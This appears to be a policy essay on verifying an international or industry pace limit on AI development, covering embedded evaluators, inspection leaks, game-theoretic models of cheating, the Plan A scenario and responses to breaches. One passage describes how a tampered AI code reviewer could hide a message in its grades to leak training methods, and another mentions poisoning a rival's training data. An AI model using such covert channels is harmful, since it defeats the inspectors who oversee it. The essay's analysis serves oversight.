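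None of the four OpenAI projects appears to measure how fast OpenAI's models are improving. METR did measure this at Anthropic, but in a separate project that began before the embedded team arrived. Embedded evaluators could use training records and logs of which models researchers use to check a simple promise such as Anthropic's 14-day rule. To check a limit on overall pace, they would also need unreleased test scores and staff interviews, like those METR used for its November report.

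Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners, who work inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider can. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect, and Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks it works against the company, because big banks get whole teams of examiners who rotate and follow procedures refined over decades. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell sells security services, not evaluations of AI models, but the staffing numbers support his claim.

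More importantly, bank examiners work for a government, which can order a bank to change what it does, while AI companies choose their own evaluators and decide how much to show them. Evaluators can put pressure on a company that cares about its reputation by publishing criticism, but they can't order it to slow down. Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators, which would make them harder to dismiss. Even then, the Chinese government would have little reason to accept an American nonprofit's word about an American company, and the US government would have little reason to accept a Chinese nonprofit's word about a Chinese company.

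### When inspection makes a country less safe

Governments may refuse each other's inspectors even when both want an agreement. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance, but not so much that it threatens the security of the country under inspection. If m is the least transparency that would prove compliance, and s is the most a country can allow without putting itself in danger, an agreement is possible only when

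m ≤ s

After the 1991 Gulf War, for example, Iraq had to prove to other countries that it had given up forbidden weapons, but those countries might have used what they learned to attack it.

A pace limit on AI would probably raise m, because inspectors have to look closely at research to tell how fast it is going. It may also lower s, because a government that believes a few months' lead in AI could decide a war will consider even a small leak dangerous.

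Model weights are the most obvious thing to steal, since a thief who copies them has the whole model. They are also fairly easy to protect during an inspection, because inspectors can test a model on the company's own computers without taking a copy of the weights. However, a dishonest inspector with access to the network could help hackers get in.

Training methods are harder to protect. To judge whether a project is capability research, an inspector may have to understand the idea behind it, and an idea that takes a few lines of code is easy to remember. Inspectors would also learn how the data centers work and which machines are essential to the company. AI Frontiers suggests that if a country refused inspections, its rival could slow it down by poisoning its training data or attacking its chips. An inspector who had spent a year there would know a great deal about how to do that.

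One reply is that confidential checks can lower m. Under New START, a country could cover its warheads while the other side's inspectors counted them, so the count revealed little about their design. The joint data center and hashed records described earlier are supposed to work similarly, and so is AI-assisted code review.

Even a check that gives very short answers can leak information. Suppose an AI reviewer gives each of 10,000 code changes a week one of four grades. Each grade carries two bits, so a week's grades carry 20,000 bits, about as much as a page of text. If someone had tampered with the reviewer to make its grades encode a message, those bits would be enough to smuggle out a training method. A single yes or no each week would leak almost nothing, but it would also give inspectors very little help in deciding where to look next.

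Human inspectors need different kinds of restrictions. METR's team at Anthropic has signed binding agreements, and even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team learns. Evaluators can also become targets. METR reported two security incidents in August. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A foreign intelligence service would try harder, especially if one small organization held the secrets of several companies.

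AI Frontiers replies differently, arguing that inspection would do little harm because the secrets leak anyway. Researchers change jobs and discuss breakthroughs in messages that much of the company can read, and a foreign government can bribe employees or hack the network. This is partly right, as Chinese companies do learn a lot from American ones. But if everything leaked, they would not still be six or seven months behind, unless chips explained the whole gap. Anthropic also hides its architecture from an evaluator it invited in, which suggests it thinks it still has something to protect. Mowshowitz blames this kind of secrecy for both companies' failure to give the full employee-like access they had promised.

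In AI, a leak can also speed up the development that the agreement is meant to slow down. An inspector who learns a training method that halves the compute needed can double the effective compute of every data center at home, whereas counting Soviet missiles did not help American inspectors improve their own country's missiles. This concern limits what evaluators can publish. Anthropic removed some of the key findings from METR's November report, including the analysis of what might hold back further acceleration. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that these details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

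McCandlish's argument is reasonable, though convenient for a company that wants to keep its methods from competitors. A regulator should be able to see the deleted pages even if the public can't. The problem is harder with a rival's inspectors, and the harm from a leak depends on the form of the limit. If both countries may improve only by the same amount each month, the country that is behind can't lawfully use a stolen method to go faster. Under a shared ceiling, it can use the method to catch up, which the leader will see as a drawback of the agreement. If the agreement collapses, it can immediately use everything it has learned.

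Negotiators could reduce the harm by showing a rival's inspectors current totals but only old code. The code would show whether earlier declarations were honest, and its methods would have lost some of their value by the time anyone copied them. A six-month delay would protect much of the American lead over China. But in Gan's full-speed scenario, six months is a third of the time AI takes to cross the whole range of F, so inspectors could confirm a breach only after it had made a large difference.

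## Incentives to defect and the time left to respond

A government or company tempted to break a pace limit must weigh what it would gain by getting ahead against the chance that others notice in time to respond. This tradeoff is easiest to change among companies under one government, because that government can change what they gain from defecting.

### Companies under one government

A company that slows down alone loses customers, staff and investors, while most of the danger remains because its rivals continue. As an invented example, suppose four equal companies each add two percentage points to the yearly risk of a disaster. If one stops, the risk falls from 8% to 6% and that company may go out of business. If all four stop, the risk disappears and none falls behind the others. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, roughly 40% of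 the American stock market now depends on hopes for AI, so investors would probably punish a company that slowed down alone.

A law can solve much of this problem, because each company then needs to trust only the regulator, not its competitors. The penalty has to be large, though. If a company would gain $10 billion by releasing a model early and has a 50% chance of getting caught, a fine below $20 billion would leave it better off cheating on average. A regulator that can block the release removes that gain. But the company could still use the model for its own research, and that use matters most for recursive self-improvement.

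Without a law, companies that agree to slow down risk breaking antitrust rules. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay better products looks like a promise to limit output. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and they settled. Companies may not be able to defend such an agreement by citing safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful.

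A company can still slow down on its own, as Anthropic did with its 14-day wait. The legal risk grows when it offers to wait only if its rivals do, but that condition would keep it from falling behind them. Congress could exempt safety agreements that a regulator has approved, or impose the limit itself. An exemption should cover only the agreed limit, since executives who meet to discuss release dates could easily go on to discuss prices.

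Critics also suspect that the leading companies want limits because limits would protect them. The suspicion is reasonable, since Altman told reporters, according to Axios, that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of *Pacing the Frontier*. At least one likely target of regulation was therefore involved in the campaign for it. Whether a limit protects incumbents depends on how it works. If compliance costs every company $50 million a year (again an invented figure), a company with $20 billion in revenue loses 0.25% of it, while a startup with $100 million loses half. As with countries, an equal monthly allowance preserves the current ranking, while a rising ceiling lets those behind catch up. A leading company that asks for a rising ceiling with low compliance costs is therefore asking for a limit that would hurt its own position.

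### Two games with different problems

Economists describe a choice like this as a game, in which each player's result depends on what both do. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did. In an assurance game, each player prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only if it fears the other will.

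Gan gives payoffs for two countries deciding whether to advance or pause. A country gets 1 point for surviving and 4 more for full strategic control, but the two countries split those 4 points equally if they make the same choice. A country loses 0.8 points if it advances and 0.2 if it pauses. A catastrophe would wipe out the points both countries gained, but these deductions would still apply. The chance of one is 10% if both pause, 20% if only one advances and 40% if both advance. If both pause, for example, each country's expected payoff is 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5.

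Raising the risk from a lone advance to 40%, and leaving everything else alone, turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game:

| Outcome for a country | Lone advance carries a 20% risk | Lone advance carries a 40% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| It advances while the other pauses | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| It pauses while the other advances | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Both advance | 1.0 | 1.0 |

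With these payoffs, a government stops wanting to advance alone when it thinks that doing so would carry more than a 34% risk. A government that believes AI is dangerous, but mainly because of the other country's carelessness, will still want to advance alone.

Agreement is easier in the assurance game but not guaranteed. In the right-hand column, a country should pause only if it is at least two-thirds confident that the other will pause too. Inspectors would mainly have to reassure both sides that neither is racing, which is easier than deterring a government that wants to cheat.

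Caring less about winning can create a game of chicken. If full control is worth 2.4 points instead of 4 and a lone advance carries a 20% risk, each country prefers to advance if the other pauses and to pause if the other advances. The country that commits to racing first then has the advantage. Control must be worth less than 2 points for pausing to be the better choice whatever the other country does.

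Most people who talk about an AI race describe something closer to the prisoner's dilemma. Lawfare writes that the participants believe the winner will "rule the world", and that coming second could mean annihilation in a war. Someone who believes this will value control very highly and waiting very little. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* who fear losing control of AI face something closer to an assurance game. Better evidence about how dangerous the models are could therefore help an agreement as much as better inspections.

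### What rivals know about each other

Knowing a rival's position can make a race safer or more dangerous. Suppose each month of safety work uses up one month of a company's lead. If the leader knows it is eight months ahead, it can spend seven months on safety and still finish first. If it learns it is only two weeks ahead, it can spend almost no time on safety without losing its lead. A leader that doesn't know its position may spend an amount of time somewhere between the two.

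*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race in which the first team to finish wins and each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, danger increased as teams learned more about each other's capabilities and their own. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) took up the same question for countries. According to Gan's summary, they studied how risk depends on uncertainty and on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning.

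Transparency could increase risk if no agreement limits AI development. If inspectors showed the United States and China that they were nearly level, both might take fewer precautions. Under a binding limit, the same information would help each side confirm that the other was complying.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for an agreement between the two countries is Plan A, a scenario that AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Without government action, companies in the scenario would have built superintelligence in 2030, but the plan delays it until 2040.

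In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. Each declares its compute, and inspectors count chips, audit data centers and make sure that training runs happen only in audited clusters. From the early 2030s, both countries build stronger models under a pace limit, a shared capability ceiling that they raise at the same time and by the same amount. In 2035 they pause with models at roughly the level of top human experts, use those models to work on alignment, and restart in 2040.

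The plan recommends publishing nearly all code, methods and experiments, while keeping model weights inside guarded data centers. Companies would have less reason to race for better methods if everyone saw the results immediately. But a secret project could also copy the published methods.

Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author contributed some of the writing, argues that China might accept because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. This is plausible, but it also explains why an American government might refuse. The blog reports that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a project using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The pause therefore has to end before then, and before the agreement collapses for political reasons, as nuclear treaties have.

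The AI Futures Project puts a secret project's chance of victory below 10% and concludes that it would not be worth trying. A reader who quotes this passage on the group's blog objects that slowing America down could be a goal in itself. China could sign, run a secret project and still benefit from the American slowdown if the project failed. This is a good objection if getting caught has few consequences, but if getting caught restarts the race, it also brings back the danger that China signed the agreement to avoid.

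Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can show whether a country has broken its obligations, but not why it should keep accepting the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change.

### How Gan tests such an agreement

Gan asks whether two countries that both want to cheat would still choose to keep an agreement to pause. He uses the payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma above. The leading country is six months ahead, and the game has five steps:

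1. The leader proposes an amount of monitoring, m, measured as the average number of times a month that inspectors would find a secret advance if there were one. The follower accepts or refuses, and a refusal means that both race.
2. If the follower accepts, each country pays 27 × m points for the monitoring.
3. Each country then pauses or secretly advances.
4. If one country secretly advances, inspectors have a limited time to find out before the advance becomes decisive. This is the response window, w.
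5. If they find out in time, the honest country can restart its own program. Both countries then get the payoff for racing, 1.0.

The chance of catching a cheater in time is 1 − e^(−m × w). A cheater who succeeds gets 3.2 points, one who fails gets 1.0, and a country that complies gets 2.5. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

m ≥ 0.383 ÷ w

The 0.383 is the natural logarithm of 2.2 ÷ 1.5, where 2.2 points is the gain from successful cheating and 1.5 points is the gain from cooperating, both compared with a race. But neither country will accept monitoring that takes away more than the 1.5 points it gains by cooperating, so m can be at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

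If the follower advances secretly, the window is the time it needs to catch up with the paused leader. At the start this takes 12 months, twice the original lead. The follower makes about 81% of its initial progress by learning from the leader, and it has less left to learn as the gap closes.

The window for responding shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding compute. A country that starts a secret advance in month 12 catches up in 8.61 months, while one that starts in month 24 needs only 5.74, even though the visible gap in capability is the same. After month 18.9, the window is shorter than 6.89 months, and the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth.

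Gan changes the example in several ways to see how long cooperation can last:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
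| AI takes 36 months instead of 18 to cross Gan's range at full speed | 19.1 |

Matched safety research makes cooperation less dangerous and so more valuable. Gan assumes it cuts the risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10% to 6.8%. Cooperation is then worth 2.6 points, and a window of 5.44 months is enough. The benefit would remain even if monitoring costs rose by up to 27%. But *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that safety cooperation between rivals carries risks. Research that makes models more reliable often makes them more useful, so some of the shared knowledge might speed up a secret advance.

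### Rivals that are nearly equal

The agreement is harder to maintain if the follower has as much compute as the leader. Gan finds that such a follower, still six months behind, catches up in 4.4 months through its own research. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at the original monitoring cost, cooperation can't hold even at the start. If monitoring costs half as much, the critical window is 3.45 months and an agreement is possible, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

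If the two countries also have equally capable models, any secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead. How long cooperation can last then depends on how large a lead must be before the other side can't recover. Cooperation can last until month 12.4 if that lead is 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, but it can't start if six months' worth is enough.

These results matter for Plan A because its shared ceiling is meant to make the countries roughly equal before the pause begins. Even the most favorable result in the earlier table, 31.8 months, is about half of the five years Plan A needs.

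### How far to trust the numbers

The dates depend on payoffs that Gan invented, and Gan says no evidence guides the values of survival and control. Small changes to other inputs also shift the dates a great deal. If the leader would win 55% of control in a race instead of half, the follower gains less by cooperating and the last date falls from month 18.9 to month 10.8. The more general finding, that a growing stock of compute shortens the time to respond, doesn't depend on these values.

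Gan also assumes that the follower would have 12 months to respond if the leader cheated. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, cooperation ends in month 12.4. Even the follower's window depends on the assumption that any loss of the lead would be a disaster for the leader. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts and still reaches the end of the range first, so this kind of cheating isn't decisive if only finishing first matters.

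The minimum level of monitoring needed for deterrence is also lower than most governments would accept, because it gives only a 32% chance of discovering a secret advance in time. That makes cheating unprofitable for a government that calculates as Gan assumes, but a government that misjudged the odds and cheated would succeed about two times in three. Catching 90% of secret advances within 12 months would require six times as much monitoring, which at Gan's price would cost about three and a half times what each country gains from cooperating.

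The monitoring cost covers money and effort but not lost secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider a main obstacle to arms control. If inspections also caused security losses equal to a fifth of the gain from cooperation, the critical window would rise to 8.6 months and cooperation would end around month 12. A one-in-five chance that a false alarm restarts the race would have the same effect, but Gan assumes that every finding is true and public.

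Deterrence can also fail when the risk of catastrophe is very high. In Gan's main scenario, racing from the start leads to catastrophe 80% of the time. If governments believed this, the honest country would rather let a cheater go ahead than restart, so its threat to restart would not be credible and no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. After 6.1 months of safety research during the pause, the danger of restarting falls enough to make the threat credible. At the original monitoring cost, cooperation can then hold until month 10.4. People who want an agreement because they think racing would very likely be catastrophic therefore need another way to respond to cheating.

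Gan assumes that a secret program's compute grows as fast as everyone else's, but Plan A's controls on chip factories are meant to stop that growth. If a country equal to its rival hid 1.5% of its compute and couldn't add any more, then by Gan's equation for progress, the secret program would need about 100 months to make the progress that a full-speed program makes in its first 12. This is roughly in line with Plan A's estimate of more than a decade, and it suggests that controlling new chips would do more for a long agreement than small improvements in inspection.

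That calculation starts at the bottom of Gan's range, but Plan A pauses at the top, where research is ten times as productive. If the hidden project obtained a copy of a model from the top of the range, and the same equation still applied, the 100 months would shrink to about ten. The plan's long pause therefore depends heavily on keeping the model weights secure.

### From a pause to a pace limit

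Gan models a pause, so his dates don't apply directly to an agreement that lets both countries keep improving. He also finds that a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research can't be overtaken, because the follower can learn from the leader only while behind. That result does apply to such an agreement, and it means a moving leader is harder to catch than a paused one.

The advantage wears off, however. The right-hand column below applies Gan's equations to a leader that keeps moving at its starting speed, and a follower that keeps to the same speed limit until it cheats:

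| Month in which the secret advance starts | Time to catch a paused leader | Time to catch a leader under a pace limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | About 31 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months | About 19 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months | About 8.5 months |
| 36 | About 3.5 months | About 3 months |

A pace limit gives much more time to respond to cheating than a pause does in the first two years, but that time also shrinks faster. Under a pause, a follower that waits before cheating benefits only from growth in compute, whereas under a pace limit its models also get better at research. Once it cheats, it can use those models at full speed while the leader is still obeying the limit.

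The limit also reduces what each country gains by cooperating. Training stronger models brings new risks even at a moderate speed, and both countries keep paying for development. If the risk under the agreement were 15% instead of 10%, the critical window would rise from 6.89 to 9.8 months, and cooperation would last until about month 22, using the figures in the right-hand column. If the agreement also saved each country only half as much in development costs, the critical window would rise to 19 months and cooperation would end around month 12. These are rough illustrations, but they show that a pace limit doesn't clearly last longer than a pause.

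In Gan's game, a country under a pause either cheats fully or not at all, but under a pace limit it can go slightly too fast. If the limit were the starting speed, a country that exceeded it by 15% would need about 13 years to gain the lead that a full-speed program builds in its first 12 months. At twice the permitted speed, it would need about two years. If inspectors could test the country's best model to within 0.05 on Gan's scale, they would see an excess almost six times that error before the lead became decisive.

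Small excesses are more dangerous when a country uses them to prepare for a sprint. The country running 15% too fast would be 0.05 ahead after a little over two years, which inspectors might dismiss as measurement error. It could then go to full speed with part of the decisive lead already gained. Inspectors should therefore measure each country's progress from the start of the agreement. If they reset the baseline to the latest measurement each year, a country could keep a small illegal gain every time.

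One clear advantage of a pace limit over a pause is that the honest country can respond faster, because its researchers are still working and its training clusters are still running. It may be able to speed up within days. In Gan's analysis of a pause, cooperation ends about four months earlier if restarting takes a month.

### Whether the leader can afford to slow down alone

Some supporters of pacing think the United States doesn't need China's agreement. *America First* argues that no other country can produce a frontier model, and asks whether America could therefore set the pace by itself. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would affect the race too little to matter. That is believable for testing and reporting requirements, but much less so for a limit that holds progress at its current speed, which in Gan's scenario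 requires a hundredfold cut in research compute.

A country with a lead can use it to reduce risk by pausing alone. In Gan's simulation, a 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, and a joint pause of the same length lowers it to 27%. But the leader's pause uses up its whole lead, while a joint pause can continue, lowering the risk to 7% after 24 months. These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country crosses the dangerous range. If it lasts until both have crossed, the risk after a 24-month joint pause is still 79%.

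The follower's catch-up time also depends on the form of restraint. In Gan's simulations, global risk rises when only the leader adopts a risk ceiling or a research lag, and the follower's catch-up time falls to as little as 1.5 months under the ceiling and 3.9 months under the lag. If the leader permanently cuts research below about 0.85% of its compute, it eventually loses the lead.

Export controls could make restraint less risky for the leader by slowing the follower. Anthropic calls American chip controls very successful, and says Chinese models remain close because of talent, loopholes and large-scale copying of American models' outputs. Anthropic would benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, but Gan's results partly support its argument. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months, while halving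 the rate at which it learns from the leader lengthens it to 14.9 months. Better security at American laboratories might therefore gain more time than tighter controls, depending on how hard each is to achieve.

Export controls also affect the negotiations. They lengthen the response window, because a follower with less compute takes longer to catch up. But if the controls make the leader more likely to win a race, the follower has less to gain from an agreement and more reason to cheat. Gan doesn't analyze the two effects together. Loosening the controls in return for inspections might be a good trade if factory monitoring kept the extra chips out of secret projects.

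### Responding to a breach

Resuming the race is a poor response to a small violation, because the honest country would lose most of what it gained from the agreement. A threat that a government would rather not carry out may also fail to deter. For small violations, the agreement could instead require the offender to pause development until the limit catches up. A country two months ahead of its allowance would pause for two months. This would cancel its gain without ending the agreement, and the other side would lose nothing by insisting on it.

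MIRI proposes responding to serious violations first with sanctions, then with cyberattacks on the forbidden project, and finally by seizing or disabling its hardware. Members with credible concerns could demand an inspection within 24 hours. A country that wanted to leave would spend 12 months helping to neutralize its chip clusters, and other members could still act against it afterwards if it raced toward superintelligence. These terms are meant for a halt in AI development, and if a pace limit used them, a country that wanted to leave would have to give up clusters it was lawfully using. Some countries might refuse to join for that reason.

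AI Frontiers adds export restrictions and sabotage of key chip suppliers to the ways either country could slow the other if there were no agreement. The risk of such measures gives both countries a reason to accept inspections. But a government might mistake a hidden attack for a technical failure, or blame a technical failure on its rival. Attacking a major power's data centers could also start a war. Such an attack would be a believable response to a project that threatened the attacker's survival, but hardly to a country exceeding the limit by 15%.

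Negotiators should settle as much of this as possible in advance. If governments start arguing about whether a breach is serious only after inspectors find it, they will use up the time they have to respond. In Gan's example, a two-month delay makes cooperation end eight months earlier.

### Countries outside the agreement

An agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly all frontier development today, but other countries could still undermine it. According to MIRI, members might move secret research to an unmonitored country, researchers might emigrate there, and companies there could undercut competitors that pay for safety. Each country outside the agreement also adds to the cost of monitoring, which discourages small countries from joining early.

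The main way to counter the incentive to defect is to control the chips. A coalition that included the United States, China, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea would control almost every essential part of the supply chain, so outsiders could not easily replace their chips as these wore out or became obsolete. Members would also forbid their citizens and companies to fund, equip or provide training for banned research anywhere. In return for joining, a country would get access to the coalition's computing clusters and help with its costs.

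MIRI compares countries outside the agreement to North Korea and Iran, which faced sanctions or sabotage over their nuclear programs. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, which makes the comparison less encouraging. AI chips are probably easier to keep from a country than uranium, because so few factories can make them, but methods are harder to withhold. MIRI accepts that better algorithms could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in compute, though it thinks this would take a country with few chips many years.

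It could happen sooner under a pace limit than under a halt, because members would keep discovering methods that outsiders could copy. If the hidden project in the earlier example used leaked methods that made its chips three times as effective each year, it would need about 37 months instead of 100. But a pace limit also offers countries more than a halt does, because access to members' models would become more valuable each year as the models improved, and most countries could never build comparable ones themselves.
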